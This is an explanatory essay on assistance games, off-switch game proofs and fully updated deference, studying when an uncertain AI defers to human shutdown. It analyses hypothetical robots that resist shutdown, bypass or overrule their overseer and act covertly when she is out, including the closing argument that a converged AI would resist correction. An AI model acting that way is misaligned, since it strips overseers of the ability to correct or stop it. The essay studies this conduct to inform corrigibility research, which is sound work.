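# Assistance games for a brain-like agent that must learn its own model of the human

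## The assistance game and the brain-like agent

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine acting together. The machine's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are, so the machine has to work them out from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard version, and people still use its title, or the abbreviation CIRL, as a name for the game. The game responds to an old worry that a machine will do harm if it competently pursues a badly stated objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sets out the alternative as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information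 about them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, studies a hypothetical "brain-like" agent that would learn about the world, including people, much as a human brain does. Assistance games are hard to apply to such an agent in practice. An assistance game starts from the designers' written description of the person, but a brain-like agent would have to form its own description, and the one part of its motivation that programmers write by hand would have no way to read it.

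### Reward, policy and inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and the reward function is the rule that sets the number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Ordinary planning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer instead watches someone behave and infers which reward function would make that behaviour sensible.

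This suggests a simple way to build a helpful machine. According to *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, people in the field once considered running inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to two flaws in such plans. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. The second flaw is more serious. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from her will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell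 argued that most of what matters in telling a machine our goals is this kind of deliberate communication.

### The parts of the game

The game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and the following parts:

- a set of states *s*, each a possible condition of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, written $a^H$ and $a^R$;
- a rule giving the chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
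- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, where θ is whatever fixes what the person wants;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players share;
- a prior, the probability distribution from which chance draws the first state and θ;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for somewhat less.

At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not, though both know the prior over θ. Both then see every state and action. They share the same reward, but the robot cannot see its value. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected total discounted reward. The human and robot need no separate instruction to teach or learn, because a robot that knows more about θ earns more reward for both.

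Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot moves second and can make ninety staples, ninety paperclips, or fifty of each. It begins with a uniform prior, which treats every θ as equally likely. Suppose she makes two staples, and the robot knows her rule, which is to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each in between.

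The robot now revises its belief, its probability distribution over θ, by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each θ by the chance that she would have acted this way if that θ were the true one, and rescales so that the total is 1:

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s;\theta)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is her policy. It gives "two staples" probability 1 when θ is below 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so the new belief is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Because the robot will get no more evidence, it does best to act as though θ equalled the mean of its belief. At 1/6, ninety staples are worth 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes ninety staples.

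The robot needs to remember just the current state and its belief about θ. θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not, so the past matters to a good choice only through the state it has led to and what it has revealed about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state and this belief, which turns the two-player game into a planning problem for a single actor who cannot see part of the state. Such problems are far easier than general games with private information on both sides, but they are still very hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes exact solutions as intractable in general and avoids the difficulty only for a special class of games.

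### The human model

The update above depends on both the person's action and the rule she uses to choose it. Suppose instead that she does whatever is best for her at that moment, as she would if she were alone. Then she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, so after seeing two staples the robot estimates θ as 1/4 instead of 1/6.

She would be unwise to behave like that. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so working alone she would make two staples. The robot would then make ninety staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, where an expert working alone would almost never do so. A robot that assumes she is acting as a lone expert therefore misinterprets her choice whenever she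 makes this small sacrifice to inform it.

Real people do not follow exact thresholds, so the theory needs a rule that allows for mistakes. This is the human model: it states how likely each human action is, given what the person wants. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, under which better actions are exponentially likelier:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s;\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, Q(s,a^H;\theta)\big)$$

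Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes the action and acts well afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks good actions. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. In the office supplies example, with θ = 0.2 and only her own two items counted, two staples are worth 1.6, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 0.4. At β = 1 she makes two staples 54% of the time and two paperclips 16% of the time. At β = 5 she makes two staples 95% of the time and two paperclips hardly ever.

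Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task in which a person steers a robot round a grid to show it which places are good, and the robot then acts alone. The robot did best when it assumed the person was moderately reliable. If it treats her actions as random, it learns nothing from them, and if it assumes she is perfect, many values of θ predict the same best path, so she can't show which one is hers.

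The wrong human model can also leave the person unable to correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure that should end up as one of two shapes. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. At a certain point her shape requires a block on the side, while the other shape allows a block on the side or on top. She puts hers on the side. That move has probability 1 under her shape and 1/2 under the other, so the robot's prior *b* for her shape rises to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* was below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, and the robot goes on to finish the wrong shape. She can do nothing at that point to prevent it, however rational the robot takes her to be. A robot that sees the same move but expects her to choose moves partly for what they convey avoids this failure.

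So the designers supply the set Θ, the prior, and the human model before the robot observes anything. Θ can be enormous. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that a reward parameter can encode any goal, such as the tests that a piece of software should pass, and they built a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. They also say that solving an assistance game requires a human model that predicts how a person will respond. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the original assumption that the person is rational, but their method still needs some rule for how she acts.

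Reward learning depends heavily on this rule. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) points out that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. Rohin Shah, in a newsletter on Russell's book *Human Compatible*, wrote that relating preferences to behaviour is extremely hard to get completely right. He hoped, without much confidence, that a robot's uncertainty would make it possible to fix the model's mistakes as they came up. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are first of all a tool for analysis, which can show what a safe interaction should look like but does not provide a method for building one.

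### The brain-like agent

Byrnes starts from four ordinary observations about the human brain, which he illustrates with a toy ball in the introduction to his *Valence series* (Byrnes, 2023). A child expects to find balls in a toy shop, so the brain has a model. If a ball lands without bouncing, the child stops expecting that ball to bounce, so the model learns from failed predictions. A child who wants a bouncy ball buys a different one, so the model guides decisions. A child who drops the ball on their foot to see what happens, and finds that it hurts, will probably not do it again, which is reinforcement learning. An agent with all four features is a model-based reinforcement learner. Byrnes does not claim that the brain works like any published model-based reinforcement learning algorithm.

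An artificial version would have four main parts. The **world model** is everything the agent has learned about its surroundings, itself and other people. It learns by predicting its next sensory inputs and correcting its errors. Its entries are unlabeled, so something in it may correspond to "ball" or "my owner is annoyed", but no programmer put it there or knows where it is. The **planner** uses the world model to come up with thoughts, which can be ideas, memories or plans. A plan includes its expected consequences. For example, someone climbing the stairs for a sweater is motivated by the thought "I'm getting a sweater", not by enjoyment of the stairs.

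The **value function** scores each thought by how good it seems, and Byrnes calls the score the thought's valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and any action it contains is likely to happen. If it is negative, the agent drops the thought and the planner produces another. The **reward module** is the only one of the four that does not learn. In people, Byrnes places it in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, old structures deep in the brain, where circuits that the genes lay down treat pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. In a machine it would be a piece of source code. (In the brain, he thinks, valence is a mixture: the learned score usually stands, but the hardwired circuits can override it.)

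Dropping a ball on one's foot shows how reward trains the value function. At first, the thought "I'll drop this on my foot" has a roughly neutral score, perhaps a slightly positive one from curiosity. When the ball lands, a pain signal reaches the reward module, which issues a strongly negative reward. The value function did not predict this, so the learning rule lowers the score it gives to whatever was active in the world model just before the pain. The next time the idea comes up, it scores badly and the planner discards it. The reward module responded only to pain and cannot refer to balls or feet, but the value function has learned to give a low score to a thought about them.

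Byrnes (2022), in *The technical alignment problem*, explains that the value function is one of a family of small predictors, all learned from scratch. Each uses the current thought to predict which signal from the reward module will follow. The designers' goals can therefore reach the agent only through the reward module's code and the experiences that trigger it. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, gives the limiting case of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games with a model it built itself. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and would never start to pursue justice. Byrnes concludes that human compassion must also trace back to something in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

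### Whether anyone will build one

No brain-like agent exists. Today's strongest AI systems are built on large language models, which developers train to predict text and then adjust with examples and human ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the dominant way to make assistants. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) considers a brain-like agent closer to MuZero than to a language model in every way that matters for safety, so the good behaviour of current chatbots reassures him very little.

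In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) explains why he expects this design to be built anyway. He believes that human intelligence comes mainly from one fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that this algorithm differs from language models and is more powerful, and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it. He also guesses that language models will level off before they can run large projects on their own. His test case, in the 2026 revision, is founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in five to twenty-five years, but says it could take more or less time.

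The guess about a plateau is the weakest of these. Byrnes conceded at the end of 2025 that it had not happened yet, and language-model agents have since done longer and more independent work. He also argues that nobody knows for certain which algorithm will matter most and that far fewer people are preparing for this one, which holds even without a plateau. His claim that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch is also disputed. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution equips the mind with specialised modules. If people were born with a ready-made concept of another person's wishes, human reward circuits would have something fixed to refer to, and the brain would be a poor guide for engineers whose agent starts without that concept.

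### The two designs side by side

In an assistance game, the designers first describe the person, and the robot learns within that description. The programmers of a brain-like agent write its reward module before the world model has learned anything, so the module cannot refer to any of the world model's concepts and has no slot for θ or for a human model. The agent will surely learn to predict people, quite possibly better than a Boltzmann formula does. But its human model will consist of unlabelled entries that are mixed in with its knowledge of kitchens and traffic and keep changing as it learns.

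Reward also plays a different part in the two agents. The assistance-game robot tries to maximise a reward it never observes. Everything it sees is only evidence about that reward, so it gains by asking and watching. The brain-like agent has a reward module that issues an actual signal, and the value function learns to favour whatever tends to come before that signal. The module can compute the signal only from what its code can access. Unless somebody finds a way to make the signal depend on what a particular person wants, the agent has no special reason to find out what she wants, beyond the usefulness of being able to predict her. Byrnes counts inverse reinforcement learning among the few interesting ideas in the small field of reward function design, but in its usual form it needs a model of the human, which the brain-like agent's programmers can't write.

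Suppose a home robot is clearing out a cupboard and finds a box of old letters belonging to the woman it works for. It could throw the box out, leave it alone, or ask her, and she can switch the robot off at any time.

In an assistance game, θ includes how much the letters matter to her. The robot has a prior over this and uses its model of the human to interpret what she does. She has not opened the box in years. If the model assumes that people reread what they treasure, this is evidence that the letters matter little to her, but it is very weak evidence if the model allows for letters that a person can't bear to read or part with. Her hand moving towards the switch is evidence too. The off-switch game, a small assistance game about whether a robot should let a human switch it off, gives conditions under which a robot that is unsure does best to leave the decision to the human.

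A brain-like robot in the same house might well understand more. After a year, its world model could contain the box, her habits, and something that corresponds to her feelings about whoever wrote the letters. But the value function scores the thought "throw the box out", and it learned from whatever the reward module rewarded. If that was tidy cupboards, the thought scores well. The robot would then treat its knowledge that she would be heartbroken as one more fact to plan with, mainly by choosing a time when she is out.

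What could programmers write in the reward module, before the robot has any concept of this woman, so that its motivation comes to refer to what she wants? And if they succeeded, would the robot still let her stop it once it was nearly sure what she would say about the letters?

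## Proofs that an uncertain agent lets itself be switched off

### The off-switch game

The woman who owns the letters can switch her robot off, but the robot could disable the switch first, or throw the box out before she reaches it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game with at most two moves. According to an old argument, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The paper examines whether this is still true when the machine's goal is to do what a person wants and the machine is unsure what that is.

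The robot moves first and has three options:

- it acts at once, bypassing her;
- it switches itself off;
- it tells her what it proposes to do and waits, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let U be the action's value to her relative to the robot being off. U takes the place of θ here, but is a single number rather than a full description of what she wants. As in any assistance game, only she knows this parameter, and both players receive the same payoff, which is U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

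Suppose she is perfectly rational, so that she lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and also at least 0. Averaging over the robot's belief preserves both inequalities:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the robot's better option if it decides alone. So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. This is the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who compare it to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

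Let G be the expected gain, E[max(U, 0)], and L the expected loss, E[max(−U, 0)]. Acting is worth G − L, because she gets both the good cases and the bad ones. Waiting is worth G, because she stops the bad ones. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and switching off by G, so its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of G and L.

In the case of the letters, let U be the worth to her of throwing the box out, and let the robot's belief about U be normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The robot thinks she would probably be glad to see the box gone, but that there is a 16% chance she would be worse off. Acting is worth 1. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting for a rational person is worth

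$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Here that comes to 0.841 + 0.242, or about 1.083. Asking her is worth an extra 0.083. That is not much, since the robot expects her to agree five times out of six, and it shrinks further as the robot grows surer.

All of the 0.083 comes from the link between her choice and U. If she let the robot go ahead with a fixed probability *p* unrelated to U, waiting would be worth *p* × E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. The robot would then gain nothing by letting her switch it off, just as it would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning that might cut its power.

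A robot kept permanently unsure would always wait, but it would be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy reading of what a customer wants. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule gives for that reading. Extra uncertainty made it wait more and help less, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose among. They also note that their model is limited because the human's decision whether to press the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn about U the other way, and then decide alone.

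### How many mistakes the robot can tolerate

People sometimes press the wrong button, so the theorem needs a version for a person who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

Take the simplest kind of error first: she presses the wrong button with probability ε, whatever U is. Waiting is now worth (1 − ε)G − εL, since she blocks a fraction ε of the good cases and lets through a fraction ε of the bad ones. Setting this against the better of acting and switching off gives a general condition. The robot does best to wait as long as

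$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{\min(G,\,L)}{G+L}$$

In the letters example, G is 1.083 and L is 0.083, so the limit on her error rate is 0.083/1.167, about 7.1%. If the robot thinks she gets it wrong more often than that, it throws the box out without asking. If the robot's belief has mean zero, G equals L and the limit is 50%, so the robot waits for anyone who is right more than half the time.

A flat error rate is a harsh assumption, because most people slip more often over trifles than over things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use the Boltzmann model. In this literature β usually stands for the noise in her choices, so a larger β means more mistakes, the reverse of the convention in the Boltzmann formula given earlier. For a normal belief they show that the advantage of waiting is

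$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, $\dot{\pi}^H$ is its derivative with respect to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term with |μ| is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The other term measures how closely her decision follows U, scaled by the robot's uncertainty.

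Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary for this case. A robot with a normal belief and a Boltzmann human does at least as well by waiting if and only if

$$|\mu| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

For the letters, this means β can be at most 0.5. A person with β = 0.5 presses the wrong button about 15.9% of the time, which is more than twice the limit for flat errors and exactly as often as the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. The robot can still wait for her without expecting to do worse, because her mistakes cluster where U is close to 0 and little is lost. The tolerable error rate therefore depends heavily on when she errs, which the robot has to predict from its human model.

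### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

Normal beliefs and Boltzmann choices are convenient assumptions, but neither is guaranteed to hold. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both. It models a person who makes mistakes as a rational player whose utility function is, with some probability, the opposite of her real one. This loses nothing, because with only two buttons every mistake is a choice of the worse one, though the model sounds odd and later writers complained about it.

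Their theorem reduces the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability *p* that U is at least 0, the average of U when it is (e⁺), the average of U when it is negative (e⁻), and her chance of choosing rightly in each case (r⁺ and r⁻). Acting is worth *p*e⁺ + (1 − *p*)e⁻, switching off is worth 0, and

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{wait}] = p\,r^+e^+ + (1-p)(1-r^-)\,e^-$$

(The last term of the printed theorem has r⁻ where it should have 1 − r⁻, but the proof is correct.) So acting is better than waiting exactly when the good that the human would wrongly block outweighs the harm she would rightly block.

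This separates two mistakes that a single ε combines, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones. Only the first can make waiting worse than acting. If she never blocks a good action, waiting is at least as good as acting no matter how many bad actions she allows, because a robot that acts alone would take all of them. If blocking good actions is her only mistake, the robot with the letters stops waiting once she does it more than about 7.7% of the time.

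Wängberg and colleagues' theorem that the five numbers are enough is exact for any belief, but only if the human's errors depend on the sign of U and not on its size. They claim too much in stating it for any human policy that depends on U. Their proof multiplies her chance of choosing rightly by the average of U, which works only if she errs as often on very good actions as on slightly good ones, and likewise among bad ones. A Boltzmann person's errors depend on the size of U as well. For the letters at β = 0.5, the five numbers give waiting a value of about 0.91, when the correct value is 1.

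In all of these versions the robot's belief about U simply exists at the start. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the robot form it. A signalling game is one in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the person's message is a set of choices between pairs of options, such as recipes for risotto. The robot fits a probability distribution over utility functions to those choices, compares a new option with the status quo, and then implements the new option, does nothing, or defers. Their result has four cases:

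| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses rationally** | No other option beats deferring | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Noise affects her choices** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected worth is at least that of acting and of doing nothing |

So when the person makes mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom sent thirty noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that kept some measure of their uncertainty did defer, and differed little from one another. If communication burdens her, a robot that is certain of her utility never defers, even if she is rational, and an uncertain one defers only if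 the expected benefit at least matches the burden. In the letters example, a question isn't worth asking if it annoys her by more than 0.083.

They assume throughout that the robot and the person share the same prior, which they say is unlikely in real applications. A sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), raises a further difficulty. A person may value options in different ways that she can't trade off, so that none is best. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick one option today and another tomorrow, and the robot takes the reversal for a mistake. The woman may be torn in this way about her letters. A robot that can't represent options as incomparable would conclude that she is unreliable and have less reason to ask her.

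### When the robot has seen something she has not

The original off-switch game gives the human all the relevant knowledge. But a robot that has been through the cupboard may know that damp has got into the box of letters, while only she knows what the letters mean to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) studies games in which each side sees only part of the situation. An optimal pair of policies gives the two players the highest expected payoff they can reach together. Even when the human is perfectly rational, the robot in such a pair sometimes bypasses her.

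In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, again with equal probability, and only the robot knows which. Running old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running new code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the system, and 5 on version 2.0.

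If the robot always waits, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. The average payoff from running the code is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1. The pair does better if the robot runs old code at once and waits only with new code. Old code then has an average payoff of 1. With new code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 2.5. The overall expected payoff is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal. However, the robot sometimes runs old code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known everything.

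They also prove when deference is still optimal. If the robot's observations tell it nothing about the situation beyond what the human's observations contain, some optimal pair of policies has the robot always wait. The original theorem falls under this case. If instead the human has seen nothing relevant beyond what the robot knows, some optimal pair has the robot never wait.

Between those extremes, giving her more information can make the robot wait less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot waits with both types, she agrees only on 2.0, and the payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the robot's best policy is to run type A immediately and wait only with type B, and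 the payoff rises to 4/3. She can then infer from the robot's waiting that the code is type B, so she can safely agree on version 1.1. If the robot waited with both types, she would risk agreeing to type A, which is worth −2 on that version.

Letting the robot and the human communicate does not always make the robot wait more often. If the robot can tell her everything it has seen, it can always wait without loss. If it can send only a few different messages, allowing it more can make it wait less often. If she can tell the robot everything she has seen, it never needs to wait.

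The optimal pair by definition gives her the highest expected payoff in the model, but Garber and colleagues argue that she could still object to it because that payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. For example, she might prefer to be asked about her own letters even when asking leads to slightly worse decisions on average. The designers could include that preference in U, but only if they thought of it.

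### Several robots and one switch

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several robots with a single overseer. They call a robot individually corrigible if it at least weakly prefers to wait when all the other robots are off. If the value of several actions is the sum of their separate values, every individually corrigible robot at least weakly prefers waiting whatever the others do. If these preferences are strict, all the robots waiting is the only stable outcome in which each robot picks a definite action.

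When the worths don't add up, robots can stop deferring. In one example, two robots each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, and the result is worth 0.4 of the first campaign's worth plus 0.6 of the second's. Each robot's belief about its own campaign is normal with mean 0.48 and standard deviation 1, and its belief about the other's has mean −0.48. With β = 1, the boundary for a single robot is 0.5, so each would wait if it were alone.

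When both robots are present, neither waits for the manager's decision. If a robot waits, the manager might stop its campaign and run only the other one, which the robot expects to be bad. Each acts to prevent this, and the only stable outcome is for both to launch without asking. One robot expects launching to be worth −0.10 and the other 0.10, while both would have expected about 0.4 from waiting. Both robots want what is good for the firm but disagree about what that is. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure across various other ways of combining the campaigns' values, and describe the additive case as the exception.

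### Two objections from Neth

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the robot may not value learning, and that even if it does, it may not learn what the human really wants. These objections also matter for the wider debate about shutdown, where Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, counts the off-switch results among the formal arguments that shutdown need not be so hard.

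I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses, provided it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real robots will meet these conditions. Designers may want a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that works with ranges of probabilities where evidence is thin. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a sensible robot would give some probability to updating incorrectly. Any of these departures can make it rational for the robot to turn down free information.

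The main theorem still holds as long as the switch works and the human is perfectly rational. Waiting then gives max(U, 0) for every possible U, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. A robot can see this without exact probabilities, even if it focuses on the worst outcomes. It doesn't need to update its beliefs either, because the human's press takes effect automatically. Neth grants in a footnote that much depends on this.

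Once the human can err, the case-by-case argument fails and the robot's attitude to risk and ignorance matters. Suppose the robot with the letters knows only that her error rate is between 2% and 12%. Waiting is then worth between 0.94 and 1.06, while acting is worth 1. A robot that judges each option by its worst case will act.

Neth's point about communication is more damaging. The human may press the wrong button, the robot may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. In an example Neth takes from Russell, a robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, booking is worth 10 and asking a rational Alice is worth 18. By the condition on ε above, Rob would still ask if about 30% of her answers were misleading. If instead the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth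 40 and asking is worth 40.5, and Rob books without asking if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. At any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking if he is confident enough.

Neth also separates deferring from learning. A robot that defers does what the human says, while a robot that learns takes her answer into account and then decides for itself. Learning still never hurts in the hotel example, since Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer and book the room regardless. Similarly, in the letters example, if the woman errs 10% of the time and says no, the robot thinks it 63% likely that throwing the box out would hurt her. But the possible benefit is larger than the possible harm, so the action is still worth about 0.15 on average, and the robot would overrule her. The average reaches zero exactly at the 7.1% limit, so that limit is also the error rate above which her no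 can't change the robot's decision.

Neth accepts that a robot's overruling someone who is probably mistaken can look reasonable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, and now they must get the prior right instead, which may be no easier. The calculations here support Neth. The Boltzmann model is more forgiving than a flat error rate, but it assumes that people are most reliable about what matters most to them. A person could easily misreport her wishes about old letters because those wishes matter to her.

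### What the robot gets for waiting

The robots in these games wait because the human's decision carries information about U that they lack. They stop waiting when they expect her mistakes to lose more utility than the information would gain. Two other approaches get deference without relying on the robot's doubt about what she wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an adapted version of Garber's game and derives deference from a small fixed set of utilities. The sequel by Benavoli and colleagues gives her shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. Both require the designers to be able to write "shutdown" into the robot's motivation.

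The off-switch proofs also need the designers to give the robot a model of the human at the start of every game. The error rate ε, the noise β, the five numbers and the function $\pi^H$ are all parts of such a model. The robot therefore never has to work out that a hand moving towards a switch expresses a judgement about U, and if the model is wrong, the proof no longer shows that the robot will let itself be switched off.

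A brain-like robot starts without a model of the human. Unless its value function comes to favour what she expresses by pressing the switch, the press only interrupts its tidying, and the robot has no more reason to leave the switch alone than it would if lightning might trip it.

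## What happens to deference when the agent's estimates converge

The robot that found the box of letters waits for the woman's decision because it is unsure what the letters mean to her. But it lives in her house and keeps learning. Suppose it starts with a normal belief about U, the worth to her of throwing the box out, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Every so often it picks up a clue about U that is as noisy as its first guess. Three clues bring the standard deviation down to 0.5, and fifteen bring it down to 0.25. If the mean stays at 1 throughout, the off-switch game gives these values:

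| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that she would be worse off | Gain from waiting for a flawless person | Highest flat error rate at which the robot still waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | 0.00018% |

If asking has no drawback, waiting for a flawless person is still never worse than acting, but at 0.25 the robot gains almost nothing by it, so any small drawback makes acting better. Even at 0.5, acting is better if the question irritates her by a hundredth of what the robot thinks the clear-out is worth.

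People make mistakes, and the woman's error rate does not fall as the robot learns more. Suppose she presses the wrong button 1% of the time. When the standard deviation of the robot's estimate is 1, the robot waits for her, but at 0.5 it already does better to bypass her. At 0.25, waiting loses about 0.01 in expected value because she would block one good action in a hundred, and it prevents only an expected harm of less than two millionths. If she says no anyway, Bayes' rule gives about a 0.3% chance that she is right, so the robot treats her answer as a mistake.

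Under the Boltzmann model, which allows for more human error, the robot tolerates the same share of mistakes from her as it would make on its own. That share, shown in the second column of the table, also goes to zero.

### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The usual reference is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. It begins with the best case for uncertainty. An AI thinks one of three utility functions is right, gives each equal probability, and thinks no single outcome does well on all three. It also believes its programmers know which one is right and would do fairly well by it if left to themselves. The AI starts to pursue the first function and sees the programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first function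 is wrong and now gives 50% to each of the others.

Suppose the AI scores 100 if it pursues the right function, 0 if it pursues the wrong one and 40 if it compromises between the two, while the programmers would score 60 without it. Picking one of the two functions at random scores 50 on average, so the AI should let itself be shut down, even though it considers people poor optimisers. This holds only if the possible functions vary enough that a compromise between them scores worse than people would. If one function counts paperclips and the other staples, filling half the universe with each beats anything people would do, so the AI carries on.

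Yudkowsky then adds the option to avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence there is, and pursue whichever function the evidence supports. This option scores close to 100. Shutdown looked best only because the AI had to choose before learning what it could from watching people. An AI that can foresee what it will do once it has learned everything has a reason to protect that future even before it finishes learning.

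Could the designers give the AI an uncertainty that it can never resolve? Yudkowsky argues that the conditions for deference rule this out. The AI defers only if it believes that people's choices track the right function, and in that case watching their choices reveals the function. If their choices are ambiguous because they do reasonably well by every function still in the running, the AI can probably do better by all of those functions at once. And if its uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, it has no reason to defer to humans. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on the average of the remaining functions, weighted by their probabilities:

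$$U_\Delta = \sum_i P(i)\,U_i$$

That average is a fixed goal like any other, and the AI will resist changes to it or to the prior it started from. Designers want the off switch in case that prior is wrong. If they knew a prior that reliably led to what people want, they could let the AI learn and would hardly need the switch.

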